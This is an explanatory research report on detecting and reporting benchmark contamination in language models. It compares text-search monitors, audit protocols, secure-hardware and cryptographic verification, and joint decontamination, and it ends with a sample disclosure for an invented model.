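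NIST does not seem to be moving towards a single procedure for AI evaluation in general. Its August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a way to build customised assessments, on the grounds that people use AI in too many ways for a rigid approach. Those assessments could still include a standard overlap check, but NIST is unlikely to impose one soon.

### Is it too early for one method?

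Zhang and colleagues would also let developers choose their own methods for now. They compare this to confidence intervals, which statisticians are expected to publish, though no outside body dictates the details. They hope that more reporting will lead to better methods and eventually to a standard.

The comparison with confidence intervals is a better argument for disclosure than for letting developers choose their own method. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Two common formulas for a 95% confidence interval give 57.0% to 63.0% and 56.9% to 63.0%. Statisticians can use either formula because both are meant to measure the same thing and they give nearly identical answers. In *QCBench*, by contrast, more than half the questions looked suspect under one threshold, and only one question did under another.

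A better argument for waiting is that an early standard may be a bad one. If every developer had adopted the proposed script in 2024, they would have standardised on 13 tokens and left out the longest match. Singh and colleagues then found that eight tokens and the longest match usually worked better, and that no single cut-off suited every benchmark. But developers could revise a standard as the evidence improved, and their figures would at least be comparable in the meantime.

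A fixed rule would also be easier to evade. If everyone counted 13-token matches, a dishonest developer could reword the test questions, train on them and report no overlap. But a developer willing to do that could already choose a lenient rule, so letting developers choose their own rules offers little protection.

### Private tests

Some researchers prefer to avoid the problem by keeping tests private. SQuAD has a hidden test set, and the data company Scale AI runs a leaderboard called SEAL on private questions. If developers never see the questions, they are much less likely to train on them, and nobody has to agree on how to search for copies.

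NIST is trying this approach too. In July 2026 it launched a programme that tests models on data withheld from developers, with the same metrics and scoring for everyone. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will begin with models that process images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to add language processing later. For now, the programme can't replace the public benchmarks on which language model developers report their scores.

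The main objection to private tests is that readers have to trust whoever runs them. OpenAI's engineers found serious faults in 82 SWE-bench Verified tasks because they could read the tasks and their hidden tests. Outsiders couldn't inspect a private benchmark this way. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) also warns that designers may choose examples that favour particular types of model, perhaps unintentionally, and secrecy would make this harder to detect.

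*Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* adds that a result means less when readers don't know exactly what the test contains. It suggests that a trusted outside auditor could help, and Zhang and colleagues also want a trustworthy third party to see the test. An auditor can check the questions, but testing a model could still leak them unless the developer promises not to train on them.

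### Newly written tests

A newly written test can't have leaked into older training data if its questions are really new, but questions adapted from old Wikipedia articles may not be. Even a new test can become outdated quickly, as ArXivMath did.

The benchmarks LiveBench and Image2Struct address this by adding new material at regular intervals. That helps, but it doesn't necessarily make the whole test new. If a benchmark of 1,000 questions replaced its oldest 100 every month, and a model's training data ended three months before the test, only 300 questions would be newer than the data. The other 700 could have leaked into the training data, so the developer would still need to search for them or report a score on the 300 new questions alone.

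Constantly replacing questions is also expensive and makes progress harder to follow, and not every field produces enough suitable material. If a model scores 60% in January and its successor scores 65% on different questions in June, the successor may be better or the June questions may be easier. Running both models on the June questions would help if the older one is still available.

### Canary strings

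Some authors put unique markers, called canary strings, in their benchmark files. Developers can discard documents that contain these markers without deciding how many matching words count as a copy, even if they have never heard of the benchmark.

Many benchmarks have no canary string to mark their questions, and when there is one, people who copy the questions to another site may leave it out. Benchmark authors also take questions from books and web pages that never had one. A filter based only on canary strings would miss all of this material, but a search for the questions themselves could find at least the exact copies.

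A canary string can also appear without the benchmark's questions, for example in a discussion of canary strings, so a model's reproducing one is evidence, but not proof, that it was exposed to the benchmark. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced such strings, and that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 later did so.

This is not surprising for Gemini, since Google relies on other filters. These may remove benchmark questions that have lost their canary strings, although the post argues that they are weaker overall. The result for Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to explain, because Anthropic's public statements often strongly imply that it filters on canary strings. Its filter may have failed, or the string may have been altered so that the filter missed it. Anthropic could find out by searching its training data for the string and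 reading the documents that contain it.

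## How could an outsider check a figure computed on private data?

Anyone can check an overlap figure by repeating the search if the developer has released its training data. When the data is private, the developer has to run the search, so outsiders need some assurance that it searched the right data with the right code.

### Searching open corpora

A scan of a corpus finds only test items chosen beforehand, so checking a benchmark published later means reading all the data again. An index avoids this, but older indexes were larger than the text itself. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that is 44% of the text's size.

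It uses an alphabetical list of every ending of the text, where an ending runs from any position to the last character. For the word "banana" the list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Each occurrence of a phrase starts one ending, and sorting puts those endings next to each other. "An" starts two neighbouring endings, ana and anana, so it occurs twice. A computer can find such neighbours quickly even in a list of trillions.

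Storing the full list takes about six times as much space as the text. Infini-gram mini stores only every 32nd position and replaces the text with a list of the character that comes before each ending. For "banana" these are n, n, b, nothing, a and a. Identical characters tend to be side by side, which makes the list easy to compress, and the software can reconstruct the missing positions and the original text from this list. Retrieving a 3,000-character passage this way can take 4.5 seconds, compared with milliseconds for a full index.

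Xu and colleagues indexed 45.6 terabytes of text in about 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors, and say that 75 such machines could have done it in 19 hours. At an assumed rent of $13 an hour, the one-machine job would cost about $16,000. Once the index is built, counting a short phrase takes less than half a second.

### What the public monitor finds

Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* is a public web page that compares 24 benchmarks with eight open corpora. The software cuts each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and labels the question "dirty" if at least 80% of those strings occur in the corpus. For large benchmarks, Xu and colleagues checked a sample of 1,000 questions. The table shows the percentage of questions that were dirty when compared with The Pile, the filtered web corpus DCLM-baseline, and six web crawls from 2025.

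| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Lowest and highest in 2025 crawls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 28.4 | 9.0–13.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.8 | 34.1 | 3.1–11.9 |
| SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 | 1.5–33.0 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7–74.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3–40.0 |
| GPQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7–2.7 |
| HumanEval | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0–0.6 |
| SWE-bench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0–0.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0–0.1 |

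One crawl contained 74.2% of the GSM8K questions, while the crawl before it contained 0.7% and the one after it 7.3%. The most likely explanation is that the crawler happened to pick up a page or two with most of the test on it. Two developers who trained on neighbouring crawls could have very different amounts of overlap even if they did everything else the same way.

Most of the matches are real leaks. Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort the dirty questions. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format. Another 1% were false positives, usually very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which appeared in an unrelated dialogue.

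The low figures are harder to trust, because the search finds only exact matches, including capitals, and covers mainly web text. The monitor finds almost nothing from SWE-bench, yet OpenAI got three models to reproduce parts of the benchmark's tasks or fixes. Their developers presumably trained them on code repositories, or on copies that differ slightly from the benchmark's text.

### The Data Contamination Database

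A 2024 workshop tried to collect such findings in a public database. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) describes 566 reports from 23 contributors, covering 91 datasets and 42 corpora or models. Each report gives the percentage of a dataset found in a corpus or model, along with the evidence. Contributors could also report that they had found nothing.

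The organisers accepted evidence for the database from any method and warned that the results are "hardly comparable". Much of the evidence about closed models came from the developers' own technical reports, so the database makes those figures easier to find but doesn't check them. In August 2024 the organisers wrote that the database was still open and they expected to add newer models. It is unclear how actively anyone has maintained it since.

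### From open corpora to closed models

Open corpora show which tests a developer could easily have picked up by accident, but not whether a particular developer did, because that developer may have filtered the same web pages, used different crawls, or added licensed books, private code and synthetic data. The newest crawl on the monitor dates from mid-2025, so the monitor also misses anything that has leaked onto the web since.

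Low overlap in open web text is even weaker evidence about a closed model, because the test may have entered at a later stage of training. For example, a search of web crawls could have missed the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. Outsiders found them only because the Allen Institute for AI had released that data too.

### The Stanford protocol

The script that Writer ran on its training data was part of a larger protocol, which Zhang and colleagues, who are based at Stanford University, designed for private corpora. It divides the work between the developer and an outside party:

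1. The outside party publishes the test sets, the search code and the code for combining the results.
2. The developer runs the search on its own machines and returns overlap scores for each test item, with separate scores for the question and the reference answer.
3. The outside party combines these into figures for each benchmark and publishes them.

The training data stays with the developer, and the public sees only the combined figures. Zhang and colleagues used the test sets from HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, but the same division of work would suit other tests and search methods.

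Reading terabytes of text takes a lot of computation, but the developer does it only once. Combining the item scores takes almost none, so the outside party can do it again whenever researchers change their minds about thresholds. Suppose five items have token shares of 95%, 85%, 45%, 10% and 0%. Two of them overlap at a threshold of 80%, three at 40% and four at 5%. Being able to change the threshold is useful because Singh and colleagues found that the best one differed between benchmarks.

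How much the outside party can change later depends on what the developer returns.

| Returned for each item | What the outside party can do without a new search |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | Count the overlapping items |
| Scores, without identities | Change the threshold or switch between scores |
| Scores, with identities | Also build a clean subset and rescore the model |
| Matching n-grams, with identities | Also calculate new scores and read the matches |

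A search for 13-grams misses an isolated run of eight matching tokens, so a shorter window would need a new search. The outside party also couldn't reliably calculate the longest match from the n-grams, because neighbouring ones may come from different documents.

In the trial, almost every developer was willing to share scores without identities, and one shared its n-grams. One developer ran only the early yes-or-no version, so nobody can adjust its figures to a different threshold.

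If a developer withholds the identities of the overlapping items, the outside party can report, for example, that 12% of a benchmark overlaps, but it can't calculate the estimated performance gain because it doesn't know which items to remove. It also can't tell whether two models saw the same questions, or check a suspicious item by hand. A developer that won't share identities could at least calculate the model's score without the overlapping items and return that as well.

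### What outsiders still have to trust

The protocol gives everyone the same code, but an outsider sees only the scores and can't tell whether the developer searched the corpus it used for training. The developer might have searched an earlier version, or a copy with the benchmark questions removed after training.

Leaving out a training stage, such as reinforcement learning, would be just as hard to notice. The omission could easily be an honest mistake, particularly if different teams manage different stages.

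The developer could also change the code or edit the scores afterwards. Even a small change to the code, such as a different tokeniser or an extra cleaning step, could lower the measured overlap without anyone intending to deceive.

### Planting known copies

An auditor can test a search by planting copies for it to find. The auditor writes 50 new questions, hides each one in an ordinary-looking document, and has the developer scatter the documents through the corpus before the search. If the search skips 5% of the files, the chance that it still finds all 50 is

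0.95⁵⁰ = 0.077,

so the test would expose the problem about 92% of the time. If the auditor also changes a few words in some of the copies, the results show how well the search copes with edits. The developer would have to say which planted questions it found, but that reveals nothing about its real data.

Testing whether the overlap search finds documents planted in the training data would take little effort and is a good way to catch mistakes. It is much less useful against fraud, because a developer that knows where the planted documents are can make sure the search finds them. It also can't reveal a dataset that the developer left out of the search. No developer appears to have published such a test on a private corpus.

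*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) proposes that benchmark designers reword their questions before release so that the choice of words follows a secret pattern. A model trained on the questions picks up traces of the pattern, and the designer can test for them. The experiments used models with one billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens. The paper describes the resulting p-value as an upper limit on the probability that the model wasn't trained on the questions, which is a common misreading. A p-value is the probability of seeing traces at least this strong if the model had not been trained on the questions.

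*STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes a test in which a benchmark's designer publishes one rewording of each item, keeps others private, and then checks whether a model favours the public one. The paper tried this by further training a one-billion-parameter model on text that included leaked test sets, each making up less than 0.001% of the total. Two rival methods did worse than STAMP. One detected a single leaked benchmark, and the other detected two.

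A designer has to add such a mark before releasing the benchmark, so neither method helps with MMLU or other tests that are already public.

### Comparing the figure with the model's behaviour

Behavioural tests can contradict a developer's figure but can't confirm it. If a developer reported no overlap with SWE-bench Verified and its model then reproduced a fix when given only the task number, the report would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend such tests as a sanity check. They also note that a developer could fine-tune a model not to reveal its training data, in which case a clean result would be very weak evidence of no overlap.

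### Auditors on site

An auditor with access to the developer's machines could run the search directly. The best-documented example comes from a copyright case in which the New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles.

In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it did "not currently have tools to search [the training datasets] efficiently". It proposed a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could inspect the data on laptops it provided. The court ordered one. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI agreed to supply two virtual machines for the searches, and the publishers' lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours on them in November. OpenAI's engineers then erased the search data on one of the machines, apparently by accident.

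In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had been able to search its training data all along and had already looked for their articles (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Their motion relies on testimony that OpenAI's representative gave in April. The New York Times (2026), which is one of the plaintiffs, reported that most of this testimony is redacted in the public documents. These are one side's allegations, not findings by the court.

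OpenAI had searched GPT-4's pretraining data for benchmark questions by 2023, so it could evidently run at least some kinds of search. That doesn't settle the dispute, because scanning once for a fixed list of questions is different from having a tool that can quickly look up millions of articles.

The case shows that outsiders can search a leading developer's private data without taking a copy away, but that they depend heavily on the developer for machines, tools and an accurate account of what the data contains. A benchmark audit should be easier, since the auditor would bring a short list of public questions and the developer would have agreed to the visit. An index like infini-gram mini's would help because the auditor could search for new questions within seconds. The developer would need to restrict the auditor to counting matches, since the index can also reproduce the text.

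### Running the search in secure hardware

Secure hardware could prove which code the developer ran. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into or change. When the environment starts, the chip signs a statement identifying the exact software running in it. The statement can include hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data.

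In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a working version for benchmark tests. The auditor and the developer each send encrypted files to the sealed area, which runs the test and publishes a signed record linking the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. They tried it on a compressed version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

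| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed area, ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor | $0.12 | 202 |

The paper's summary gives the cost as 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a graphics processor. The second figure seems to leave out the cost of the sealed area itself. Based on the prices in the table, the full cost is about 48 times that of a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in security could reduce the overhead to about five times.

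They didn't search a training corpus, but the technology may be better suited to that than to running a model, because an n-gram search needs neither a graphics processor nor much memory. Searching ten terabytes at ten megabytes a second normally takes about 278 processor-hours. If the overhead were again 2.2 times, it would take about 610, which a large developer could easily manage.

The signed record would prove that the published code searched data with a particular hash, and that nobody edited the scores. Outsiders would still have to trust the company that made the hardware. They would also have no proof that the developer trained the model on that data and nothing else.

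### Proving which data trained the model

Cryptography could in principle let an outsider check such a figure. A zero-knowledge proof shows an auditor that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer publishes commitments to its dataset and model. These keep the dataset and model secret but prevent the developer from changing them later. The developer proves that training on the dataset produced the model, and an auditor can then request any calculation on them, which could include an overlap search.

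Proving every step of the training is difficult because it takes so long. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and a large language model needs far more computation per step.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by having the developer prove how well a model predicts a text, instead of proving the overlap figure. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses the text, and the developer produces the proof. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations takes 131 seconds, and a complete proof would take longer. The auditor can check the proof in less than half a second.

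This doesn't directly show what was in the training data, but it could make behavioural tests possible on closed models that don't reveal their token probabilities. CoDeC, for example, needs two measurements for each of about 100 items. With one 131-second proof per measurement, the proofs would take a little over seven hours. The developer also couldn't substitute a different model for the test.

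### Checking the training run by repeating parts of it

A developer can keep records of training and let an auditor repeat some of the steps, instead of proving every one. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), the developer hands over its data, code and copies of the model saved during training. The auditor tests whether each saved copy is unusually good at predicting the data that the developer says the model had just been trained on, then repeats the training for any suspicious segments. The order of the data depends on a hash of the whole dataset, which makes it very hard to invent a different dataset that fits the same records.

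Not counting the retraining, the tests add about 1.3% to the computation used for training. They work well against large deceptions, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the tests can't detect small additions of undeclared data. This is a serious weakness for checking overlap, because a benchmark is tiny compared with a training corpus. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

The software in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) comes closest to what an overlap check needs. It runs during training and, after every update, adds an entry to a signed record with fingerprints of the model and of the data used in that update. It also repeats a random sample of the updates to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. Afterwards, an auditor can ask whether a particular piece of text was in the training data.

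| Method | Largest model tested | Cost | Links the model to its data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per training step | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds per text, for the main operations | No |
| Training transcripts | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% more computation, plus retraining | Yes, except for small additions |
| Training Witnesses | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Yes, with a small chance of missing a false entry |

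The random checks are less effective against a small leak than a large one. Suppose the software repeats 1% of the updates. If a developer hid undeclared test questions in 500 updates, the chance of escaping every check would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. But a whole benchmark could fit into a single update of a large model, and the developer would escape detection 99% of the time. Repeating more updates would help but would take more computation.

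Liu and Sharma also assume that the developer can't tamper with the recording program, even though it runs on the developer's own machines. They disguise the program's code to make tampering difficult, but this is a weaker guarantee than a mathematical proof. The record identifies exact pieces of text, so it wouldn't reveal a reworded question. The program also has to run from the start of training, so it can't produce a certificate for a model that already exists.

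## What would a common protocol have to specify?

Even when two developers report overlap honestly, their figures can be impossible to compare for any of at least eight reasons. A common protocol would need a rule for each.

| Requirement | What goes wrong without it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact test set and split | Developers check different questions under one name | Almost nothing |
| Training stages and dates | One developer searches data that another leaves out | Good records |
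| One fixed text search | Identical data gives different percentages | One pass through the corpus |
| A score for every item | Nobody can change the threshold or find items that are clean for several models | Revealing which items overlap |
| Results at several thresholds | A convenient cut-off hides most of the overlap | Almost nothing |
| Scores on all items and clean items, with error bars | Readers mistake chance for an effect | Almost nothing |
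| A search for semantic duplicates | Reworded copies count as clean | Computation and human review |
| A miss rate measured with planted copies | A poor search looks like clean data | Preparation before the search |

Zhang and colleagues proposed shared test sets, a fixed search and item scores. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing the thresholds along with the gain. No published protocol appears to combine all eight elements.

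### Which test and which training data?

Even the name of a benchmark can be ambiguous. *SRPO* (2026), which describes a training method for long reasoning tasks, reports no overlap with the 448 questions of "GPQA Diamond". But GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and 448 is the size of the main GPQA set. The check may be sound, but a reader can't tell which set it covered. Reporting a hash of the test file would identify the set with little effort.

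The benchmark version a protocol specifies should include the marking rules. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes how the data company Surge AI gave an NVIDIA model further training and tested it on GDP.pdf, a set of questions about documents. The trained model scored 24.2% with the published marking criteria. After Surge AI dropped 49 criteria it judged broken and clarified 27 others, the same model scored 31.0%. An overlap statement reported with one of these scores doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

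Developers also have to report which benchmark splits they searched for. The Allen Institute for AI removed every split of its benchmarks from the midtraining data for *Olmo 3*, partly because it sometimes tests on training splits to get a larger sample. If overlap with any split counted as contamination, a model legitimately trained on a training split would look badly contaminated.

Zhang and colleagues write that it is important to be precise about the training set, but their proposal does not cover this. A protocol could require one line for each training stage, stating whether the developer searched its data and when the newest text in it was collected. The dates would also help to estimate false alarms, because a document written before a benchmark existed can't be a copy of it, and any match must come from a shared source or from chance.

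### Eight tokens or thirteen?

Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the methods disclosed by seven leading developers and found no consensus on n-gram size, which ranged from 10 to 20. The Stanford proposal fixed the window at 13 tokens, but later results from Singh and colleagues support a window of eight tokens, with thresholds tuned to each benchmark.

A single search can resolve the disagreement over window size. The software looks for runs of eight matching tokens and extends each one until the texts differ, as the K2 Team did for *K2-Horizon*. The items with runs of 13 or more are the ones a 13-token search would have flagged, so the developer can report both figures and the longest match after reading the corpus once. Short runs are common, so the software has more candidates to extend than in a 13-token search.

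The protocol would also have to name one public tokeniser for all developers to use. *SRPO* counts eight-token runs with the tokeniser of Alibaba's Qwen3, while *MeditronFO* (2026), a report on medical language models, uses the tokeniser of Apertus, another open model. Eight tokens may cover different amounts of text under the two tokenisers.

A common protocol would also need a rule for normalising text, but there is little evidence on what that rule should be. Singh and colleagues got their best results with a longest-match method that used no normalisation. They suspect that normalisation made two other methods worse on TriviaQA for the Pythia models, but they saw this on only that benchmark.

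Thresholds are harder to reconcile, because tuning them for each model means the percentages can't be compared across models. The best thresholds Singh and colleagues found ranged from 4% to 40%. A protocol could require results at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, which roughly covers that range.

### A fixed baseline and a tuned analysis

The best compromise is probably to require two results from each developer. The first is a baseline that uses the same settings for every developer, so that results can be compared even if the settings are imperfect. The second is the developer's own best analysis, using whatever window, weights and thresholds it can justify, which should give a better estimate of how much overlap raised the score.

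Llama 3 shows why one result is not enough. If Meta had reported a baseline at several thresholds alongside its tuned figure of 1% for MATH, readers would also have seen high overlap with a gain near zero.

Under this arrangement, a developer can put the more flattering number in its announcement and the other in an appendix. A protocol can reduce this risk by reserving the phrase "baseline overlap" for the result of the fixed search and requiring that number wherever the benchmark score appears. Journalists and customers could still quote the wrong number.

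### Why a shared tool is not enough

At least three projects have used the Allen Institute's decon program to look for train-test overlap, but their results can't be compared because they used it differently. The institute tuned the program's score by reading examples, and searched mainly midtraining data. The K2 Team lengthened the matching window and searched all of its training data. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a method of preparing web text for training, applied the program to 62 million pretraining documents and removed those that scored above "the configured threshold".

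*FLUX* reports 243 contaminated documents, about four in a million, and calls the rate negligible. The same search matched 322 MMLU evaluation instances. If no question was counted twice, that is about 2% of the benchmark, and few people would call that rate negligible. The software gives both figures, so a reporting rule has to specify which one the developer publishes.

### Separate clean subsets can mislead

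Suppose models A and B take a test of 1,000 items and each developer searches its own data correctly. The items fall into four groups.

| Items flagged for | Number | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 600 | 70% | 70% |
| A only | 200 | 90% | 90% |
| B only | 100 | 40% | 80% |
| Both | 100 | 90% | 90% |

Model A scores 73% on the whole test and model B scores 77%. Each developer then removes the items flagged for its own model. That leaves 700 items for A, which answers 460 correctly (65.7%), and 800 for B, which answers 600 correctly (75%). Removing the overlap seems to have more than doubled B's lead, from 4 points to 9.3.

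But the two clean scores come from different sets of items. A's clean subset includes the 100 items flagged only for B, which seem hard, since A gets 40% of them. B's includes the 200 items flagged only for A, which seem easy, since B gets 90% of them without having seen them. On the 600 items that are clean for both models, each scores 70%.

This is the main reason to publish each item's score with its identity. A developer unwilling to do so could instead publish its list of clean items at each threshold, which would reveal less than publishing the matching text would.

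Shared subsets shrink as more models join a comparison. If 20% of the items were flagged independently for each of ten models, only about 11% of the test would be clean for all ten. Missed copies also accumulate. Suppose that 30% of the items overlap with each model's data, again independently, and that each search misses a tenth of them. For one model, 4% of the items that look clean would really overlap. The share of the subset that overlaps with at least one model's data would be 8% for two models and 29% for eight.

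### Joint decontamination

*Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and Wei, 2026) proposes a way to choose a shared subset without searching any training data. The method, Joint Envelope Conformal Selection (JECS), aims to keep the proportion of contaminated items below a chosen limit, such as 10%. An item counts as contaminated if any of the models was trained on it.

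The method needs a calibration set of items that were definitely in every model's training data. For each model, the auditor measures how familiar each item looks, for example with a variant of Min-K% Prob. A candidate item then gets the value

p = (1 + c) / (m + 1),

where m is the number of calibration items and c is how many of them look no more familiar than the candidate. If there are 99 calibration items and four look that unfamiliar, p is 0.05. A low value suggests that the model was not trained on the candidate, because very few items from its training data look so unfamiliar.

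The auditor repeats this for every model and keeps the highest value. An item with 0.02 for one model and 0.40 for another gets 0.40, because an item is unusable if even one model trained on it. A standard statistical procedure could then select the items with low values, which would be safe but far too strict. If eight models had all trained on an item and their values were independent, the highest would fall below 0.5 only 0.4% of the time, whereas the procedure allows for this happening 50% of the time.

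JECS corrects for this by using the high values, which come mostly from contaminated items, to estimate a cautious upper bound on how often a contaminated item gets a low value. It then rescales all the values accordingly before selecting items. Liu and colleagues prove that the expected share of contaminated items in the selected subset stays within the limit as the number of candidates grows. The guarantee applies to the average, so a particular subset could exceed the limit.

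They also tested selecting items separately for each model and combining the results. In a simulation with four models, about 76% of the candidates were contaminated for at least one model, and the limit was 10%. Keeping the items selected for at least one model left contamination at 76%. Keeping only those selected for all four reduced it to 37%, and JECS reduced it to 3.8%.

The percentage of clean items the method keeps varies greatly. The table shows this percentage, compared with the stricter procedure, in tests with 16 fine-tuned versions of each model and a 10% limit.

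| Texts | Model | Stricter procedure | JECS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXivTection | GPT-NeoX-20B | 87.2% | 93.9% |
| ArXivTection | LLaMA-7B | 71.5% | 84.1% |
| ArXivTection | Pythia-6.9B | 9.4% | 44.7% |
| WikiMIA | GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.2% | 44.3% |
| WikiMIA | LLaMA-7B | 12.0% | 40.0% |
| WikiMIA | Pythia-6.9B | 0.0% | 0.3% |

In the last case, contamination stayed under the limit, but hardly any test items remained. With 16 versions of the newer Qwen3.5-9B and recent research abstracts, JECS kept more than 98% of the clean items. These conditions were favourable because the models had just seen the contaminated texts several times in fine-tuning. A text that appeared only once in pretraining would be much harder to recognise.

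The proof rests on three assumptions. The most important is that calibration items look as familiar to a model as contaminated test items do. The second, stated loosely, is that high values are at least as common as low ones among contaminated items. This could fail if a developer had made only some of the models unlearn certain texts. The third is that among items with high values, contaminated ones tend to have higher values than clean ones.

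A suitable calibration set may be hard to find for commercial models. About 100 items were enough in the experiments, and Liu and colleagues suggest taking them from benchmark training splits and from sources that developers disclose, such as Wikipedia. But a developer may have trained its model dozens of times on a popular training split and only once on a leaked test question. The leaked question would then look unfamiliar by comparison, get a low value and be wrongly classified as clean.

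JECS covers only exact copies, and it needs token probabilities, which are often unavailable for closed models. When developers publish item scores, a text search is a more direct way to find the shared subset. JECS is more promising for open-weight models whose developers publish nothing about overlap. Once the auditor has measured familiarity, the selection takes under a minute on one processor core.

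### Searching for reworded copies

A protocol that relied only on text matching would miss many reworded copies. To measure how many, Xin (2026, *What Should We Remove?*) checked 16 open collections of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning against six benchmarks. Two reviewers who couldn't see any similarity scores judged 594 pairs of training and test problems. The table shows results for collections and test questions that Xin set aside from the start, and how many of the full 1.67 million problems each rule would remove.

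| Rule | Flagged pairs that were real | Real pairs found | Problems removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Exact or close text match | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| Text match or similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
| Text match or similarity of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% | 2,720 |
| Text match or similarity of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% | 1,491 |
| Judgement by a language model, with simple rules for unjudged pairs | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

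"Real pairs found" includes only pairs that at least one search found, so the true rates are lower. The close text match was also strict, since it generally required half of a problem to match in 13-token runs. A search for eight-token runs would probably have found more than 30%.

Still, no similarity threshold did well on both measures, which is a good reason not to make one a protocol's final test. At a threshold of 0.80, 52 of the 59 removals that the reviewers checked individually were mistakes, often involving problems with a similar subject or method. The text-matching rule was also unstable, and only 18% of the pairs it flagged on the other collections were real. The language model's judgements held up on both.

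The protocol should therefore use similarity to find candidates and a judge to confirm them, and define what the judge should look for. NVIDIA's prompt in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* has separate labels for direct copies, paraphrases, training problems whose solution gives away the test answer, and problems that only use the same method. Xin likewise separates problems with changed numbers from reworded ones, and doesn't count those with changed numbers as exposure. Spiesberger and colleagues used a broader definition for CodeForces. Publishing a count for each label would let readers apply either definition.

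This requirement takes the most resources to meet. A developer could reasonably search all its post-training data and only a sample of its pretraining text, as Spiesberger and colleagues did, provided it states the size of the sample.

### Measuring what the search misses

Telling clean data from a poor search requires enough planted copies. A search that finds all 30 planted copies could still be missing nearly 10% of such copies, because a search with that miss rate would find all 30 about 4% of the time. If the search finds all of 300 planted copies, the upper limit on its miss rate falls to about 1%.

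The copies should include edited and reworded versions, with a separate result for each kind. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a benchmark on cell biology, tested its text search on 500 altered texts of each kind. After manual review, it found no duplicates between its own training and test sets, and it reports this as "no confirmed overlap" rather than claiming that the data has no leaks. A protocol could use that wording whenever a search finds no overlap.

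### A sample report

The following report is for an invented model, Heron 2, and an invented benchmark, QuizBench.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test set | QuizBench 1.2, test split, 1,000 items, with file hash |
| Data searched | Pretraining, midtraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, collected up to 31 March 2026 |
| Data not searched | One licensed archive, 0.4% of tokens |
| Baseline search | Protocol version 1, runs of at least 8 tokens, extended |
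| Items with any match | 310 with a run of 8 tokens, 140 with a run of 13 |
| Score on all items | 74.0% ± 2.7 |
| Semantic search | All post-training data and 2% of pretraining text, 34 further items confirmed |
| Score without those 34 and the items flagged at 20% | 72.2% |
| Developer's own analysis | Gain of 1.8 points, with the threshold chosen on half the items and the gain measured on the rest |
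| Planted exact copies | Text search flagged 100 of 100 at the 20% threshold |
| Planted copies with every tenth token changed | Text search flagged 9 of 100 at 20%, semantic search found 96 |
| Planted paraphrases | Text search flagged 2 of 100 at 20%, semantic search found 83 |
| Item file | Longest match, token share and result for each item |

The baseline results by threshold, using the longest match, would follow on the same page.

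| Threshold | Items flagged | Score, clean subset | Estimated gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 72.3% ± 3.3 | 1.7 ± 1.7 |
| 10% | 240 | 72.1% ± 3.2 | 1.9 ± 1.4 |
| 20% | 120 | 72.5% ± 3.0 | 1.5 ± 0.8 |
| 40% | 80 | 72.8% ± 2.9 | 1.2 ± 0.6 |
| 80% | 45 | 73.2% ± 2.8 | 0.8 ± 0.4 |

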